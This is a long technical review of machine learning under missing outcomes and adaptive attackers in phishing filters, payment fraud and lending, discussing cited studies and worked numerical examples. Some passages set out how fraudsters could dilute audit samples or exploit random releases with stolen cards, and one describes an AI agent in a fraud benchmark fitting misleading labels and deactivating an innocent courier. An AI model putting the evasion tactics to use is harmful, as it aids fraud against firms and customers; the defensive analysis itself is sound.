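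| Kind of message | Legitimate | Phishing | Phishing share | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password notice | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| Newsletter | 880 | 80 | 8.3% | 0% |

This filter stops only 8 of the 100 phishing messages, so a game with two crude kinds of message is not much use by itself. But the game predicts where the other phishing messages will go, and a classifier with access to more features can use that prediction.

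The prediction's accuracy depends on the estimated shares of each type of sender. Suppose that the sample used to set up the game contains only 50 of the 100 phishing messages. The calculated equilibrium still has 20 open attempts and a 40% blocking rate, but only 30 disguised messages, and the estimated phishing share among newsletters falls from 8.3% to 3.3%. The entire undercount falls on the disguised messages, which are the most important ones for the filter to predict.

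With many kinds of message, an exact equilibrium is hard to compute. Figueroa and colleagues approximate one with a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but still make mistakes. In its usual form, a player chooses option a with probability

exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(a′)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of option a and the sum runs over all the options. When λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the mistakes die out. If the filter in the invented mailbox blocked every notice, an open attempt would be worth 0 and a disguised one 0.6. About 35% of phishers would still try openly at λ = 1, but only 5% at λ = 5. Some allowance for mistakes seems sensible, since phishers rarely know exactly how a filter works.

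### How the game enters training

The 2009 classifier is an online version of the weighted-margin SVM, which Wu and Srihari introduced in 2004 to add prior knowledge to training. Each example that encodes this knowledge has a confidence attached to its label, and the higher the confidence, the further the example should lie from the boundary. In a simple version, an example labelled with confidence 0.9 should score at least 0.9 on the correct side, and one with confidence 0.5 at least 0.5. L'Huillier and colleagues derive the prior knowledge from the game, so both the labels and the expected behaviour of phishers affect the boundary. The 2017 paper also proposes simpler learners modelled on the Perceptron.

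The 2017 tests used phishing emails from Nazario's public archive and legitimate emails from the public corpus of SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter. The features included structural properties, such as links and embedded code, and the presence or absence of selected words. Each selected word had to appear in the results of singular value decomposition, which compresses a large table of word weights into a few underlying dimensions. It also had to appear in either a keyword ranking or the results of a topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together.

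L'Huillier and colleagues describe their classifier as "highly competitive" with earlier online algorithms, and Figueroa and colleagues call their approach "competitive with benchmark online learning algorithms". Neither phrase means that the method clearly beat the others. The main reason for modelling an attacker is that attackers adapt, but the phishers in the archive wrote their messages without encountering this filter, so the test provides little evidence about how it handles adaptation. The two classes also came from different archives, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising which archive a message came from, which is itself a selection bias.

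### What a biased sample does to it

Realistic phishing data are scarce, so researchers often build their own data sets or artificially enlarge existing ones. In a master's thesis at Louisiana Tech University, Barboza Morais (2022) examined the selection bias that can arise when people generate new samples from existing ones. According to the abstract, Barboza Morais investigated how this bias affects the adversary-aware SVM, using support vectors to represent the bias. That is a reasonable choice because the SVM's boundary changes only if the support vectors do. Researchers in different fields have not agreed on how to measure bias, according to the abstract, so another measure might give different results.

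Barboza Morais and Chowriappa (2022), in *Effects of Selection Bias on Online Adversarial Aware SVM*, address the same question for a classifier that faces an evasion attack. Selection bias is different from class imbalance, which is a large difference between the numbers of phishing and legitimate examples. Imbalance is normal in email, but Gu, Ni and Wang (2014), in *Online Imbalanced Support Vector Machine for Phishing Emails Filtering*, warn that a standard SVM can give suboptimal results when only a small percentage of messages are phishing.

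An invented example shows how an SVM can be sensitive to selection bias but not to class imbalance. Three legitimate messages score 0, 1 and 2 on a scale of suspicion, and three phishing messages score 4, 6 and 8. The threshold with the widest margin is 3, halfway between 2 and 4.

| Training sample | Legitimate | Phishing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 3 |
| Without 6 and 8 | 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 3 |
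| Without 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 6, 8 | 4 |

Dropping the phishing messages that score 6 and 8 leaves three legitimate messages for every phishing message, but the threshold stays at 3 because neither was a support vector. Dropping only the message that scores 4 leaves the classes less unequal but moves the threshold to 4, so a phishing message scoring 3.5 now gets through. A phisher whose message scores 5 can also now evade the classifier by lowering the score by just over one point, instead of more than two.

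Generating more examples doesn't fill the gap. A program that interpolates between phishing messages scoring 6 and 8 might add a hundred messages that score about 7, and the threshold would stay at 4. A program that alters existing messages more freely could create an unrealistic phishing example with a score of 3. Adding that example to the complete sample would move the threshold to 2.5, so the filter would block a legitimate message scoring 2.8.

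The example assumes that the two classes separate cleanly. When they overlap, many messages from both classes become support vectors, and the number in each class matters again, which fits the warning from Gu and colleagues. An SVM that tolerates class imbalance on one collection of mail may therefore do badly on another.

In the thesis abstract, Barboza Morais describes a bias that comes from how people generate samples, not from the classifier's past decisions. A filter that gets labels only for delivered mail produces a different bias, which also changes over time. Suppose the filter in the example has a threshold of 4 and a user reports the phishing message that scored 3.5. Retraining moves the threshold to 2.75, halfway between 2 and 3.5. The filter now blocks legitimate messages that score 2.8, and no user report will correct this error. An experiment with samples fixed in advance cannot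 show this sequence, in which correcting one error causes another.

### Manipulated features with true labels

Network operators who sort traffic by priority face a similar attacker, because some applications disguise their traffic to get faster service. *Robust Online Learning against Malicious Manipulation and Feedback Delay*, by Li, Liang and Tizghadam, studies an online linear classifier for this problem and proves bounds on its regret.

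In the model, a malicious sender weighs the benefit of a more favorable classification against the cost of changing its features. For example, if each unit of change in a feature gains the sender 0.8 and a change of d units costs 0.4·d², the net gain, 0.8·d − 0.4·d², is largest at d = 1. With a linear classifier and a quadratic cost, the best change doesn't depend on the feature's original value. An operator who knows the sender's costs can therefore calculate the shift, but still doesn't know which senders are malicious.

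Li and colleagues developed one algorithm that needs only the features as received and the true labels, and another that also needs the attackers' cost function. Both have sublinear regret under mild conditions, so their average disadvantage against the best fixed classifier shrinks towards zero. The first two rows of the table below come from a test in which half the senders were malicious and could see each new version of the classifier immediately.

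| Delay before the true label arrives | Accuracy without the attackers' costs | Accuracy with the attackers' costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 91% | 93% |
| Random, 0 to 20 rounds | 88% | 93% |

Knowing the attackers' costs thus added two to five percentage points. This is a rough estimate of the benefit of modelling the attacker, though for network traffic rather than phishing. The guarantees cover only linear classifiers, and Li and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

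Both algorithms also depend on true labels, which can arrive late but must arrive whatever the classifier decided. This is easier to arrange for network traffic than for many other systems, because low-priority traffic still crosses the network and the operator can examine it afterwards. If the labels for one class never arrived, the delay would in effect be infinite, and the guarantees would not apply.

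Li and colleagues also describe a method by Sethi and Kantardzic for detecting attacks without waiting for labels. It trains two classifiers on separate sets of features and measures how often they disagree. In a phishing filter, one might use the words and the other the links. If phishers rewrite their text but keep the same kind of links, the two will start to disagree. A phisher who changes both at once could escape detection. Even a correct alarm doesn't show which classifier is wrong, so someone still has to label the disputed messages.

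An email operator can usually get those labels without putting users at risk, because a blocked message stays on the server, where an analyst can read it. In the example with six messages, labelling the blocked message that scored 4 is enough to bring the threshold back to 3. An analyst auditing a sample of blocked mail would find such messages eventually, and would find them sooner with extra checks just above the threshold.

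## Payment fraud systems that never see what they block

Blocked payments are much harder for an analyst to judge than blocked emails. An analyst can read a blocked email to judge whether it was phishing, but the best evidence of card fraud is a complaint from the cardholder, and cardholders don't complain of fraud when no money has left their account.

### From purchase to chargeback

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how an anti-fraud department works, based on experience at the travel site Booking.com. When a customer tries to pay, a decision system combines a model's score with rules written by fraud investigators. It then lets the payment through, asks for extra verification, blocks the payment or sends it to an investigator. If the cardholder later disputes a payment that went through, the card issuer can reverse it,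 which is called a chargeback.

Selection starts before the payment model scores a transaction, because many sites also screen logins. An update to the login model changes which fraudsters reach the payment stage, so the payment model's training data no longer match the mix of fraud it has to detect.

Blocking a payment also causes outcome censoring, meaning that the decision prevents the outcome. The operator can only suspect that the payment was fraudulent, and Tax and colleagues say that suspicion shouldn't count as a label.

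Manual review adds a different bias. Investigators have little time and tire of false alarms, so the system mostly sends them payments with high fraud scores. Most of their labels are therefore for these payments, although the model might improve more with labels for payments it can't classify confidently. Investigators also miss some well-hidden fraud, which can then enter the training data labeled as legitimate.

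Chargebacks cover the low-scoring payments that nobody reviews, but they arrive late. An investigation takes between minutes and days, while outside fraud reports take days or weeks. Suppose 100 of last week's payments were fraudulent and cardholders have disputed 20 of them so far. A model retrained today on last week's records would treat the other 80 as honest. Waiting for the disputes fixes the labels but leaves the model weeks behind the fraudsters. Tax and colleagues cite a compromise by Dal Pozzolo and co-authors, who train one model on investigators' labels and another on the slower outside reports.

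### Treating blocked cases as confirmed fraud

Many operators nevertheless use the payments they block as training examples of fraud. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) call this common practice and simulate its effects in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*. Several of them worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. The study used over 500,000 online applications to open accounts at a large retail bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. Blocking an application raises the same problem as blocking a payment, because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have committed fraud.

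The simulation ran for four rounds, moving forward a month each time. In each round, it trained a model and applied it to later applications. After the first round, the applications labeled "fraud" in the training and validation data were the frauds that earlier models had missed and every application that those models had flagged. In each round, the bank set its threshold so that the model flagged 5% of the honest applicants in the validation data, a limit that banks often use to avoid losing customers. Pombal and colleagues then used the original labels to measure the real false alarm rate.

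The real rate roughly tripled between the first and last rounds while the bank still believed it was 5%. A short calculation shows how this can happen. The first model flags 5% of honest applicants, and the bank records them all as fraudsters. If the second model learns to recognise applicants like these, flagging them again doesn't count as an error. The bank then lowers the threshold until the model also flags 5% of the applicants still recorded as honest. After k rounds, the real rate is

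1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 5% after one round, 9.8% after two, 14.3% after three and 18.5% after four. The calculation assumes that every model learns all its predecessors' mistakes, and real models will learn only some of them. But it explains why the bank's own figures stay at 5%, since each mistake removes an honest applicant from the group in which the bank counts mistakes.

Older applicants fared worst, with their real false-alarm rate rising from 8% to 30%. For younger applicants, Pombal and colleagues report 15% in both the first and last rounds, but they also say the rates tripled, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. They note that fraudsters tend to pose as older people, who get larger credit lines. That may be why a model is more likely to flag honest older applicants.

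The researchers also tried a standard fairness correction, giving each age group its own threshold so that both had the same false-alarm rate in validation. The gap between the groups still tended to widen, because the correction relied on the same false labels. Dropping older training data brought the bank's believed rate closer to the real one, but seemed to increase the disparity between age groups. Pombal and colleagues conclude that operators should deal with the missing outcomes before trying to guarantee fairness.

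Another of their simulations modeled fraudsters who adapt. The researchers added two artificial features that made fraud in one group easy to spot in the training data, then made these features useless in the test period, as if that group's fraudsters had changed their methods. Of the 50 models they trained, those that would have been best without the change were neither the most accurate nor the fairest after it. These models had relied mostly on the two features and failed to learn other patterns that still worked. An operator can't see this weakness in old data, because the two features still work there.

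### SR-Fraud and the missing false blocks

In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) describe an attempt to learn from payments despite censored outcomes. They developed the system at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, as a second check on risky or ambiguous payments. A large language model reads the details of a payment and the user's recent history, and assigns a risk level from 1 to 5. The system blocks levels 4 and 5. The language model never changes, but a second process proposes new rules once a week, and an ordinary program tests them against payments whose outcomes are at least two weeks old. The rules can only block payments at level 3 or release payments at level 4.

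The evidence for these two changes is very unequal. If a level-3 payment turns out to be fraud, the chargeback shows that the system should have blocked it, but a wrongly blocked level-4 payment has no outcome to reveal the mistake. Tan and colleagues therefore use level-3 payments as a stand-in for level-4 ones. If small payments of a certain type at level 3 almost always turn out to be honest, the system treats level-4 payments of that type as mostly honest too, and may release them.

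The assumption is probably too generous, since the level-4 payments presumably had features that led the language model to rate them as riskier. Tan and colleagues tested the assumption by choosing the releases again using those payments' true outcomes. Both methods selected the same type of payment, but the stand-in selected a slightly broader range. With the true outcomes, the system would have caught another 2.7% of all frauds.

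The outcomes were known only because the test data contained no payments that Coinbase's earlier screening had blocked. All 16,140 payments in the nine-week test, 813 of them fraudulent, had gone through. The test therefore shows that the stand-in works fairly well for payments that SR-Fraud would have blocked, but not whether it works for payments that the earlier screening did block. Fraudsters also couldn't react, because the recorded payments stayed the same whatever SR-Fraud decided. In live use, someone could send harmless level-3 payments of one type until the system started releasing level-4 payments of that type.

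The best-known baseline in the test was CatBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, SR-Fraud differed from CatBoost in recall, the share of frauds a system catches, and precision, the share of blocked payments that are really fraud.

| SR-Fraud compared with | Precision | Recall | Fraud caught by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost trained once, blocking 5% of payments | +4.5 points | +12.3 | +11.7 |
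| CatBoost trained once, blocking as many payments as SR-Fraud | +6.8 | +8.2 | +7.3 |
| CatBoost retrained monthly, blocking as many payments as SR-Fraud | +3.1 | +3.7 | +1.9 |

None of the differences in the last row is statistically significant. The fairest reading is that SR-Fraud clearly beats a model that is never updated and may or may not beat one that is retrained every month. The weekly learning also contributed less than the design might suggest. When Tan and colleagues froze the rules at the start of the nine weeks, the share of fraud value caught fell by 4.3 points, but recall fell by only 0.5 points. SR-Fraud caught far more of a burst of 206 small frauds in the eighth week than CatBoost did, but the outcomes came too late to inform its weekly rules. The language model had detected the unusual behaviour in the users' histories.

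In a version of Reflexion, an earlier method used for comparison with SR-Fraud, the language model wrote itself notes each week about its mistakes and read them before judging later payments. It got the same evidence as SR-Fraud, largely missed fraud. With Sonnet 4.6, the share of payments it blocked rose from 6% without the notes to 15% with them, and with GPT-5.4 it rose from 9% to 41%. Tan and colleagues attribute the increase to notes that were too broad and that nothing verified. The evidence probably contributed too, since most of the mistakes the model could read about were payments it should have blocked.

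### A good score on the wrong labels

In real data nobody knows how much fraud a company has missed, so researchers sometimes use simulations, where all the fraud is known. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) simulated a food delivery platform in New York with 81 million orders in a year and several kinds of fraud. AI agents were given the company's records, but not the simulator's list of who committed fraud.

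In one task, an agent had to find couriers who stole orders after picking them up. The company's risk engine had warned 659 couriers in the first half of the year. The simulator's list shows what became of them:

| | Thieves | Not thieves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated by the engine | 199 | 4 | 203 |
| Never deactivated | 254 | 202 | 456 |

The engine was almost always right when it deactivated a courier, but more than half of the couriers it left alone were also thieves. The agent had to review another 308 couriers, whom the engine had first warned in the second half of the year and never deactivated. The prompt suggested that the engine's earlier decisions showed how to tell a thief from an unlucky courier.

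OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the suggestion. It counted a courier as a thief if the engine had deactivated him or staff had confirmed a theft, and as honest otherwise. It fitted several statistical models to these labels and tested them on a later period, where their AUC was 0.932. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen courier labeled a thief above a randomly chosen one labeled honest, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Astra then deactivated one courier, who wasn't among the 78 thieves it was supposed to find.

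The table shows why the AUC was so misleading. A perfect detector that ranked every thief above every honest courier, in random order within each group, would have an AUC of only about .71 when measured against the engine's decisions. It would lose points whenever it ranked one of the 254 uncaught thieves above a thief the engine had deactivated. A model that copied the engine exactly would score 1. (These figures leave out the thefts that staff had confirmed, which Astra also counted.) A score of .932 therefore mostly shows that Astra's models resembled the engine. They were of little use on the new list because it contained only couriers the engine hadn't caught.

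With a shorter prompt that didn't mention the engine's history, Astra compared the physical evidence of each delivery with the building it was meant for. It found 40 of the 78 thieves and deactivated no innocent couriers. Across 47 combinations of model and effort setting, the average score rose from 8.8 to 32.0 out of 100. Tomitsuka and colleagues caution that the longer prompt recommended the misleading labels and that the two prompts differed in other ways. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI agents choose bad labels on their own, or that statistical models are worse than rules.

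Incomplete labels can also make a good detector look bad. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) tested a detection method on a real case of card fraud at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia. According to police labels, only 17% of the users the method flagged were fraudsters. When people examined flagged users whom the police hadn't labelled, the estimate rose to at least 87%.

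### Paying for an audit sample

An operator needs some labels from transactions that neither the model nor the investigators selected. Tax and colleagues write that many e-commerce firms use a control group, always approving a certain percentage of transactions. Firms can use the outcomes of these transactions to train models and set thresholds. If an approved payment turns out to be fraud, the firm also knows both what approving it cost and what blocking it would have saved.

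The drawback is that the firm knowingly lets some fraud through, at a cost that depends on which payments it releases. Suppose a firm blocks 800 payments of €20 and 200 payments of €1,000, and 30% of each group are fraudulent.

| Audit | Small payments released | Large payments released | Expected fraud let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of everything | 40 | 10 | €3,240 |
| 10% of small, 1% of large | 80 | 2 | €1,080 |

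The second audit costs a third as much and produces more labels. Under the weighting explained earlier, each small payment released counts as ten and each large one as a hundred. With two large releases, the firm can only estimate 0, 100 or 200 fraud cases among the large payments, when the truth is 60. The estimate is right on average but too imprecise to use in any single round, so the firm would have to combine many rounds, and fraudsters may change their behaviour in the meantime. A firm that worries mainly about large losses may still prefer the more expensive audit.

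Tax and colleagues describe cleverer rules for choosing which payments to release. The rules come from research on multi-armed bandits, which studies the trade-off between using what a learner knows and finding out more, and they favour payments with a low expected cost or an uncertain outcome. Some of them always pick the highest-ranked payments, so the rest have no chance of release and weighting can't correct for their absence. Thompson sampling, which Tax and colleagues also mention, chooses partly at random, so an operator can estimate and record each payment's chance of release.

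Fraudsters can also exploit the releases directly. If the firm draws lots separately for each payment and releases 5%, someone who tries a stolen card 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one payment through. If the firm instead draws once per card and applies the result to all later attempts, the chance falls to 5%. The firm can also cap spending on any audited card.

Audits of a blocked category need to continue even after it looks free of fraud. Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters occasionally go back to old methods to check whether the system still catches them. If a category shows no fraud this month, fraudsters may have abandoned it only while the block lasts.

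### How fresh the evidence has to be

Audit results also go out of date. To account for this, Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes letting a firm automatically approve or block payments in a range of scores only if recent random audits show a low enough error rate in that range. All other payments go to human reviewers.

Deng first proves that audits alone can't justify such a decision. The outcomes of today's payments aren't known yet. All the payments that the system approves today could turn out to be honest, or all could turn out to be fraudulent, and the data available today would look the same in both cases. The firm therefore has to assume some limit on how fast risk can rise. Deng's test is

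upper bound from audits + assumed daily rise × average age of the evidence ≤ permitted error rate.

The upper bound allows for chance in the sample. If none of the audited payments is fraudulent, about 149 audits are enough to show with 95% confidence that the fraud rate is below 2%. If the allowance for ageing evidence takes up half of the permitted 2%, the audits must show a rate below 1%, and the firm needs 299. The full framework requires more audits because it tests many thresholds repeatedly.

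In Deng's tests on a public set of online payments, even a slow rise in fraud could rule out automatic approval. By the first day of the test, 6,643 audits of low-scoring payments had found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.3%. The upper bound on the rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system could approve these payments automatically if their fraud rate wasn't rising. But the evidence was 15.2 days old on average, and a rise of more than about 0.006 percentage points a day would have pushed the bound over the limit. Over the whole test period, the system could automate 84% of decisions if the firm assumed no rise, 53% if it allowed for a rise of 0.02 points a day, and 5% if it allowed for 0.05 points.

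A firm might assume a small rise because that lets it automate more. In a separate simulation, a firm that assumed half the true rise approved an unsafe range in up to 61% of runs, compared with about 4% when it assumed the right amount. The assumption is especially doubtful with fraudsters, who can switch methods overnight and have a reason to do so just after an audit.

Audits also take up reviewers' time. With labels arriving after three days, the online-payments data gave this result:

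| Share of payments audited | Share of payments that people review in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

The firm can't justify automating much with too few audits. Above the best audit rate, extra audits add more work than they save by allowing further automation. That rate varied between data sets and with the delay.

The results are less reassuring for blocking than for approval. Deng required that at most 5% of automatically blocked cases be legitimate. Of the three main data sets, only the one of Bitcoin transactions ever provided enough evidence to allow automatic blocking. Deng also simulated the audits from complete public labels, so an audit always revealed the truth. In practice, an analyst who reviews a blocked payment gives an opinion, and the firm has to release the payment to learn the outcome.

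### Fraudsters who dilute the sample

Even when an audit is perfectly random and its results are fresh, fraudsters can lower the fraud rate it measures by adding harmless payments. Suppose a blocked category contains 300 frauds among 1,000 payments, and fraudsters add 9,000 harmless payments of the same kind. An audit that releases a random 5% would then find about 15 frauds in 500 payments and put the fraud rate at 3% instead of 30%.

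The estimate is unbiased, since 3% of the payments in the category are fraudulent. Random auditing removes the bias that the system creates by blocking payments, but not the bias that an attacker creates by changing which payments arrive. If the firm unblocks every category with a fraud rate below 4%, it will unblock this one. The fraudsters can then stop sending harmless payments, and all 300 frauds will go through in every round until enough chargebacks arrive.

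Diluting a blocked category also costs the fraudsters little. The system blocks 95% of their harmless payments, so they pay only for the 450 that the audit releases. If they also control the receiving accounts, they lose only the fees.

One reply is to measure money instead of counting payments. Suppose the frauds average €500, the 700 honest payments average €100, the added payments are €1 each, and the firm earns 3% on every honest payment. Unblocking the category would cost €150,000 in fraud and bring in €2,100 from honest customers. The 9,000 added payments cut the fraud rate by a factor of ten but would bring in only another €270, which hardly affects the decision.

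To make the category look as if it would break even, the fraudsters would have to raise the added payments to about €550 each. Since only 450 of them go through, the fees would come to about €7,400, compared with about €13 for the €1 payments. That is still a good investment for someone who expects to steal €150,000, so measuring value helps most in combination with other defences. It also makes estimates less stable, because a few large payments can dominate the result.

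Counts and values can differ a lot even without such tricks. In one of Deng's data sets, fraud's share of the automatically approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments. In the Bitcoin data, its share of the money was only about a twentieth of its share of the payments. Deng's test limits the number of errors but only reports their value, so a firm using it would need a separate limit on losses.

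The firm can also limit how many payments from one account count towards an estimate. If the 9,000 harmless payments come from 30 accounts and the firm counts at most five per account, only 150 of them count. If the other payments all come from different accounts, the estimated fraud rate is then 300 out of 1,150, or 26%. To get it back down to 3%, the fraudsters would need 1,800 accounts.

According to He and Loh, fraudsters can cheaply add accounts, scripts and devices, but not places to collect the money, because each extra merchant account, bank card or person who moves the money requires identity checks or recruiting. A large, cheap operation therefore tends to send payments from many accounts to few recipients. Their method looks for recipients with an unusually high share of payments that have some weak warning sign, such as a phone with its security restrictions removed. In a case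 of abused promotions, one sign was right only 16% of the time on its own but more than 91% of the time when they combined it across recipients, and the method still found over 99% of the known fraudsters.

Dilution is harder against such a measure. Suppose that 5% of all payments come from altered phones, but 990 of the 1,000 payments to one merchant do. In a simplified version of the method, that merchant's share is about 136 standard deviations above the normal one. Adding 9,000 payments from ordinary phones reduces this to about 22, still above the threshold of 10 that He and Loh used in the promotions case. The fraudsters would need to add about 13,500 such payments to get below the threshold, and only payments that reached the merchant would count. He and Loh acknowledge that the method should work less well where fraudsters can collect money without strict identity checks, for example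 through lightly regulated cryptocurrency services.

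## Lending to applicants who adapt to the rule

Like a payment firm, a lender learns the outcome only for the applicants it accepts. Applicants know that the lender's decision depends on their records, and many try to improve those records before applying. Websites offer plenty of advice on how to raise a credit score with little effort.

Applicants' adaptation and the lender's missing outcomes make each other worse. Applicants alter their records to get accepted, so the training data pairs altered records with outcomes that reflect the original ones. Applicants too far below the approval threshold to reach it have no reason to alter anything, so the lender has unaltered records for many refused applicants but no outcomes. If the altered records lead the lender to a wrong rule, the good applicants it refuses can't reveal the mistake because they have no loan to repay.

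### The model

Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, combine one-sided feedback with strategic agents, people who alter their recorded features within a limited budget of effort. Each of T applicants has d features x, such as income and past repayments. The lender announces a linear rule, which adds up the weighted features and accepts anyone whose total reaches a threshold. The applicant sees the rule and may change the features before reporting them, by a distance of at most δ, the effort budget. If the lender grants the loan, its reward is

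θ·x + noise,

where x stands for the features before any change and θ for weights that the lender doesn't know. An alteration thus affects the decision but not the repayment. A refusal brings a fixed reward r₀, such as zero, which the lender does know.

Harris and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed rule the lender could have used if every applicant had reported truthfully. This standard is harder to meet than the best fixed rule against applicants who manipulate, but a lender who knew θ could meet it by raising the threshold. Suppose the only feature is a score, applicants can raise their recorded score by up to 1, and a loan to someone with a true score of s earns €100 × (s − 5) on average.

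| True score | Average profit on a loan | With the bar at 5 | With the bar at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | −€50 | reports 5, accepted | reports 4.5, refused |
| 5.5 | €50 | reports 5.5, accepted | reports 6, accepted |
| 7 | €200 | reports 7, accepted | reports 7, accepted |

With the bar at 6, the lender accepts exactly the people it would have accepted at 5 if everyone had been truthful. But creditworthy people with true scores between 5 and 6 now have to alter their records to get a loan.

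### Learning only from unaltered records

The main algorithm has to learn θ from the loans it grants. It accepts the first d applicants whatever their features, so they have no reason to alter those features. It then fits an ordinary least-squares regression to their outcomes. It handles each later applicant in three steps. In these steps, x′ is the reported record, θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights, and ‖θ̂‖ is the length of θ̂.

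1. It accepts the applicant if θ̂·x′ is at least r₀ + δ·‖θ̂‖. The extra term is the most that a change of size δ can add to the total.
2. If the total is strictly above the threshold, the algorithm concludes that the applicant altered nothing. It adds the features and the outcome to its data and updates the estimate.
3. If the total is exactly on the threshold, the applicant gets the loan, but the algorithm doesn't learn from the outcome.

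The conclusion in step 2 depends on applicants altering their records no more than they must to get the loan. Those who need to alter a record stop when it reaches the threshold, so anyone whose record is above the threshold did not need to alter it.

Including the loans at the threshold would distort the lender's estimate. In the invented case, people with true scores between 5 and 6 all report 6, and their loans earn about €50 on average, half of what a true 6 earns. Suppose the lender fits a line to equal numbers of loans at recorded scores of 6, 7 and 8, with average profits of €50, €200 and €300. The line puts the break-even score at about 5.5, while the loans at 7 and 8 alone give the correct score of 5. Relying on the 5.5 estimate, the lender raises the bar to 6.5 and refuses people with true scores between 5 and 5.5, whose repayments would have revealed the error. According to Harris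 and colleagues, least squares on all accepted cases does not converge to the true weights if even a constant fraction of applicants alter their features.

This algorithm relies on two assumptions instead of the random acceptances that the apple-tasting learners for spam use. It assumes that reward is linear in the features, so a line fitted to accepted applicants also holds for refused ones. It also assumes that applicants are diverse enough that the accepted ones still differ from each other in every feature.

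The algorithm also has less data to learn from. If r₀ is zero and applicants' features are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, the choice of linear rules doesn't affect the expected share of provably unaltered cases. For ten features, that share is about 38% when δ is 0.1, but only 6% when δ is 0.5.

### Accepting everyone first

Harris and colleagues also analyse a simpler method, which avoids manipulation during learning altogether. The lender accepts everyone for the first T₀ applicants, so nobody has a reason to alter a record and every outcome is usable. It then estimates the weights once and applies the raised threshold to everyone else. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

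T₀ + T · d^(3/2) / √T₀.

The T₀ term accounts for the bad loans made at the start, and the other term accounts for later mistakes caused by an imprecise estimate. Their sum is smallest when T₀ is roughly d·T^(2/3), and the sum is then of the same order.

For a million applicants and ten features, this means accepting about 100,000 people unconditionally. The model assumes that the same kinds of people apply throughout. But a lender known to accept everyone would attract people who don't intend to repay, and would learn about a population that stops applying when the offer ends.

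### A million applicants and ten features

The table shows the guarantees for T = 1,000,000 and d = 10, again without constants and logarithms. A single wrong decision adds at most about one unit of regret, so a bound of a million or more guarantees practically nothing.

| Method | Bound | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main algorithm, rough form | (1−δ)^(−d) · √T | 2,900 | 1,024,000 |
| Main algorithm, fuller form | d^(5/2) · (1−δ)^(−d/2) · √T | 535,000 | 10,100,000 |
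| Accepting everyone first | d · T^(2/3) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Method for adversarially chosen applicants | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | 316,000 | 316,000 |

In the rough form, given in the paper's introduction, the factor (1−δ)^(−d) is about 2.9 for δ = 0.1 and 1,024 for δ = 0.5, with d = 10. This form makes the main algorithm look far better than accepting everyone first when manipulation is limited, but it leaves out powers of d. Under the fuller form, from one of the paper's theorems, accepting everyone first has the better guarantee. At δ = 0.1, the main algorithm's guarantee becomes better only after about 24 billion applicants.

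That theorem's bound is also pessimistic, because it uses a crude estimate of how many unaltered cases the lender will see. Using the exact share of unaltered cases for evenly spread applicants lowers the main algorithm's bound to about 85,000 at δ = 0.1 and 770,000 at δ = 0.5. The two methods are then roughly equal when applicants can alter little, but accepting everyone first is clearly safer when they can alter a lot.

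The missing constants aren't small either. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the lender tolerates a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the paper's formula for T₀ requires about three million acceptances out of one million applicants. The bounds are useful for comparing how regret grows, but not for predicting a lender's losses.

A lender that doesn't know how many people will apply can run the accept-everyone-first method in blocks that double in length, then switch to the main algorithm at a point calculated from d and δ. The expected regret is at most four times that of the better of the two methods.

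In the last row of the table, applicants no longer come from a fixed population. An adversary chooses their true features, though not their outcomes, and the regression methods can have regret that grows in proportion to T. The method for this case keeps a grid of candidate rules and picks one at random for each applicant, favouring rules that have done well. It can update only the rule it used, because an altered record doesn't show what the same person would have reported under another rule. With a million applicants and noise of 1, the prescribed grid has only about two values for each weight, which helps explain why the guarantee is so weak.

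### Testing the assumptions

The regression guarantees weaken in inverse proportion to the diversity of the applicants, measured by how well they cover the sparsest part of the feature space. Real features tend to be correlated. For instance, few people have both a very high income and several recent defaults. If some combination never occurs, the guarantee disappears. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Bietti and co-authors, in which a learner without deliberate exploration came second among many methods across a large number of data sets. This is encouraging, but the people in that comparison weren't manipulating their features.

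The lender also has to know δ. In the invented case, a lender that overestimates δ and sets the bar at 7 refuses creditworthy people with true scores between 5 and 6, because they can't reach the bar. If the lender instead underestimates δ and sets the bar at 6 when applicants can add 2 points, everyone with a true score between 4 and 6 reports 6, and the loans at the bar earn nothing on average instead of €50. The altered records still land exactly on the bar, so they stay out of the training data. The lender could therefore treat low earnings on loans at the bar as a sign that it has underestimated δ.

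Assuming the same budget for everyone is even less realistic. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) let the budget differ between people and hide it from the learner. They give the example of students from poor families, who are less able to afford retaking an admission test. Similarly, a lender that raises its cutoff from 5 to 6 refuses honest applicants between 5 and 6 who lack the means to alter their records.

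Shao and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on what the learner sees. If it sees each person's original features before choosing a rule, it can eliminate half of the remaining candidate rules with every mistake, so it makes at most about ten mistakes with 1,000 candidates. They cite a result by Ahmadi and co-authors that if the learner sees only the altered features, the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of candidates, even if the learner knows how people can manipulate their features. All these learners find out every person's true label, but lenders don't.

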